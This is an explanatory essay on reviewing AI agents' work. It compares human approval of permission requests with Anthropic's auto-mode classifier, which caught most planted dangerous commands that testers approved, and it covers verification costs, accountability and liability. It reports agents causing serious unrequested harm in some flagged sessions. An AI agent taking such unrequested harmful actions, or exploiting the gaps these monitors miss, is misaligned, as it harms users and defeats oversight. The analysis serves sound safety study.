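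Anthropic tested how attentively 1,053 paid testers reviewed permission requests. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier judges each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in a test environment on somebody else's project, so they had less to lose than developers whose own files were at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because customers get more out of an agent that doesn't stop to ask. Even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

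Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the decline, but so could experience, since all the earlier requests had been ordinary. Testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands caught only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6% (943 of 1,053), because the testers refused just six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. This suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognize.

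The results favor the classifier for this task, but they don't show how often it blocked safe commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

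Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. That seems right, provided there are few enough approval requests to read. A person can review two requests a day, each with an explanation of what could go wrong, much better than 200 bare commands.

Agents' work still needs review without approval requests. At businesses that adopted auto mode, users produced about 25% more pull requests. They spend less time approving individual steps, but someone has more finished work to review.

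### Can AI checkers remove the limit?

Catalini and colleagues argue that human verification, not intelligence, will limit economic growth as agents take over more work. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is

wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to learn an outcome, from milliseconds for a programming error to years for an investment. Experience helps reviewers judge sooner, but experienced reviewers also earn more. For example, a reviewer who works twice as fast for three times the pay costs 50% more per check.

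In this model, a task is safe to delegate if the agent costs less than a worker and checking its work costs less than the company is willing to spend. Catalini and colleagues expect a growing share of tasks to meet the first condition but not the second. They also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink, because agents are taking over the junior work that gives people the experience to review. Experts add to the problem when they correct agents, because their corrections become training data for their replacements.

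The model's central conclusion depends partly on the definition of "verification". When a machine can do a check, such as a software test, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as execution. "Verification" then covers only the checking that machines can't do, so it is bound to stay scarce relative to the work they can do. The important question is how much of that checking will remain, which can't be determined from the theory.

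Others expect very little human review to remain. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes researchers who have declared "the end of code review", and companies such as OpenAI and StrongDM that have built systems to develop software with little or no human involvement. Those who disagree think people must stay accountable and take part in every step of review.

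If an AI checker catches 89% of errors, like the classifier, and checks the model that makes errors in 30% of items, only 3.3% of items still contain an error. When a missed error wastes 400 minutes, the checking-time formula then puts the best human check at three minutes per item, down from 25. But if the remaining errors are harder for people to find, so that k falls from 0.1 to 0.05, a human check is no longer worthwhile. With the same lower k but a loss of 40,000 minutes, the reviewer should spend 84 minutes on each item, despite the AI checker. With these numbers, those who want to drop human review are right only about ordinary work, not work where an error could waste months.

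Catalini and colleagues object that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two can share blind spots. The risk is real, but people share blind spots with AI too, as the permission experiment suggests. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website. Its engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the estimate is a good reason to add an AI reviewer. It doesn't show what would happen if the engineers stopped reviewing, because it leaves out the bugs they caught.

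If an agent harms someone, a person or a company should have to answer for it, and a named reviewer has a reason to object. This argument from accountability holds even if people aren't better at finding errors. For example, courts have punished lawyers who filed invented citations, and *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) reports that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because skipping the check has worse consequences than doing it.

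However, a reviewer's signature isn't enough to ensure accountability. A reviewer who gets seven and a half minutes for code that needs an hour may well miss an error, but can still take the blame for it. Mandatory review makes sense if the reviewer has enough time and can refuse the work without being punished for the delay. Otherwise, it would be more honest to hold the company responsible for the result and let it decide how to check.

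### Who pays for review, and who bears the missed errors?

The person who starts an agent often leaves the review to someone else. Cao gives the example of cURL, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, which offered rewards for reports of security flaws. In 2025, AI generated about 20% of the reports. Only around 5% of all reports were valid, so reviewers had to read about 20 to find one real flaw, while the senders risked almost nothing and might have won a reward. The maintainer considered ending the payments.

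Reviewers inside companies also do extra work for agents that other people started. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than code written by people. If a company measures developers by how much they produce, the person who opened the pull request gets the credit and the reviewer looks less productive.

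Missed errors may harm yet another group, the people who read the work. One examination of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, found fabricated citations in at least 50, although three to five experts had reviewed each of those papers. Cao argues that people stop checking when the effort outweighs what they expect to gain. A volunteer reviewer gains little from looking up 40 references, while the reader who relies on a false one bears the loss. Scarce expertise is only part of the problem, since software can check whether a cited paper exists. The conference could require authors to run that check before submitting.

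Suppose a missed error does 400 minutes of avoidable harm. If the reviewer bears only a quarter of that harm instead of all of it, then under the formula their best checking time for the 30% model falls from 25 minutes to 11, and the residual error rate rises from 2.5% to 10%.

Catalini and colleagues reach the same conclusion about companies. If a company doesn't pay for the harm its agents do, its spending on verification falls towards the minimum, and customers or the public bear the losses. They propose making companies liable and letting insurers price the risk. Insurers would then have a reason to demand planted-error tests and random samples before covering an agent's work.

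Liability works best when someone notices the error and can trace it to its source. A customer whose data disappears will complain the same day. But if an AI summary leaves out a study's age range, a doctor may apply the study to patients who are too young and never find out that the summary was wrong. When errors are that hard to notice, whoever publishes the work should pay to have it checked first.
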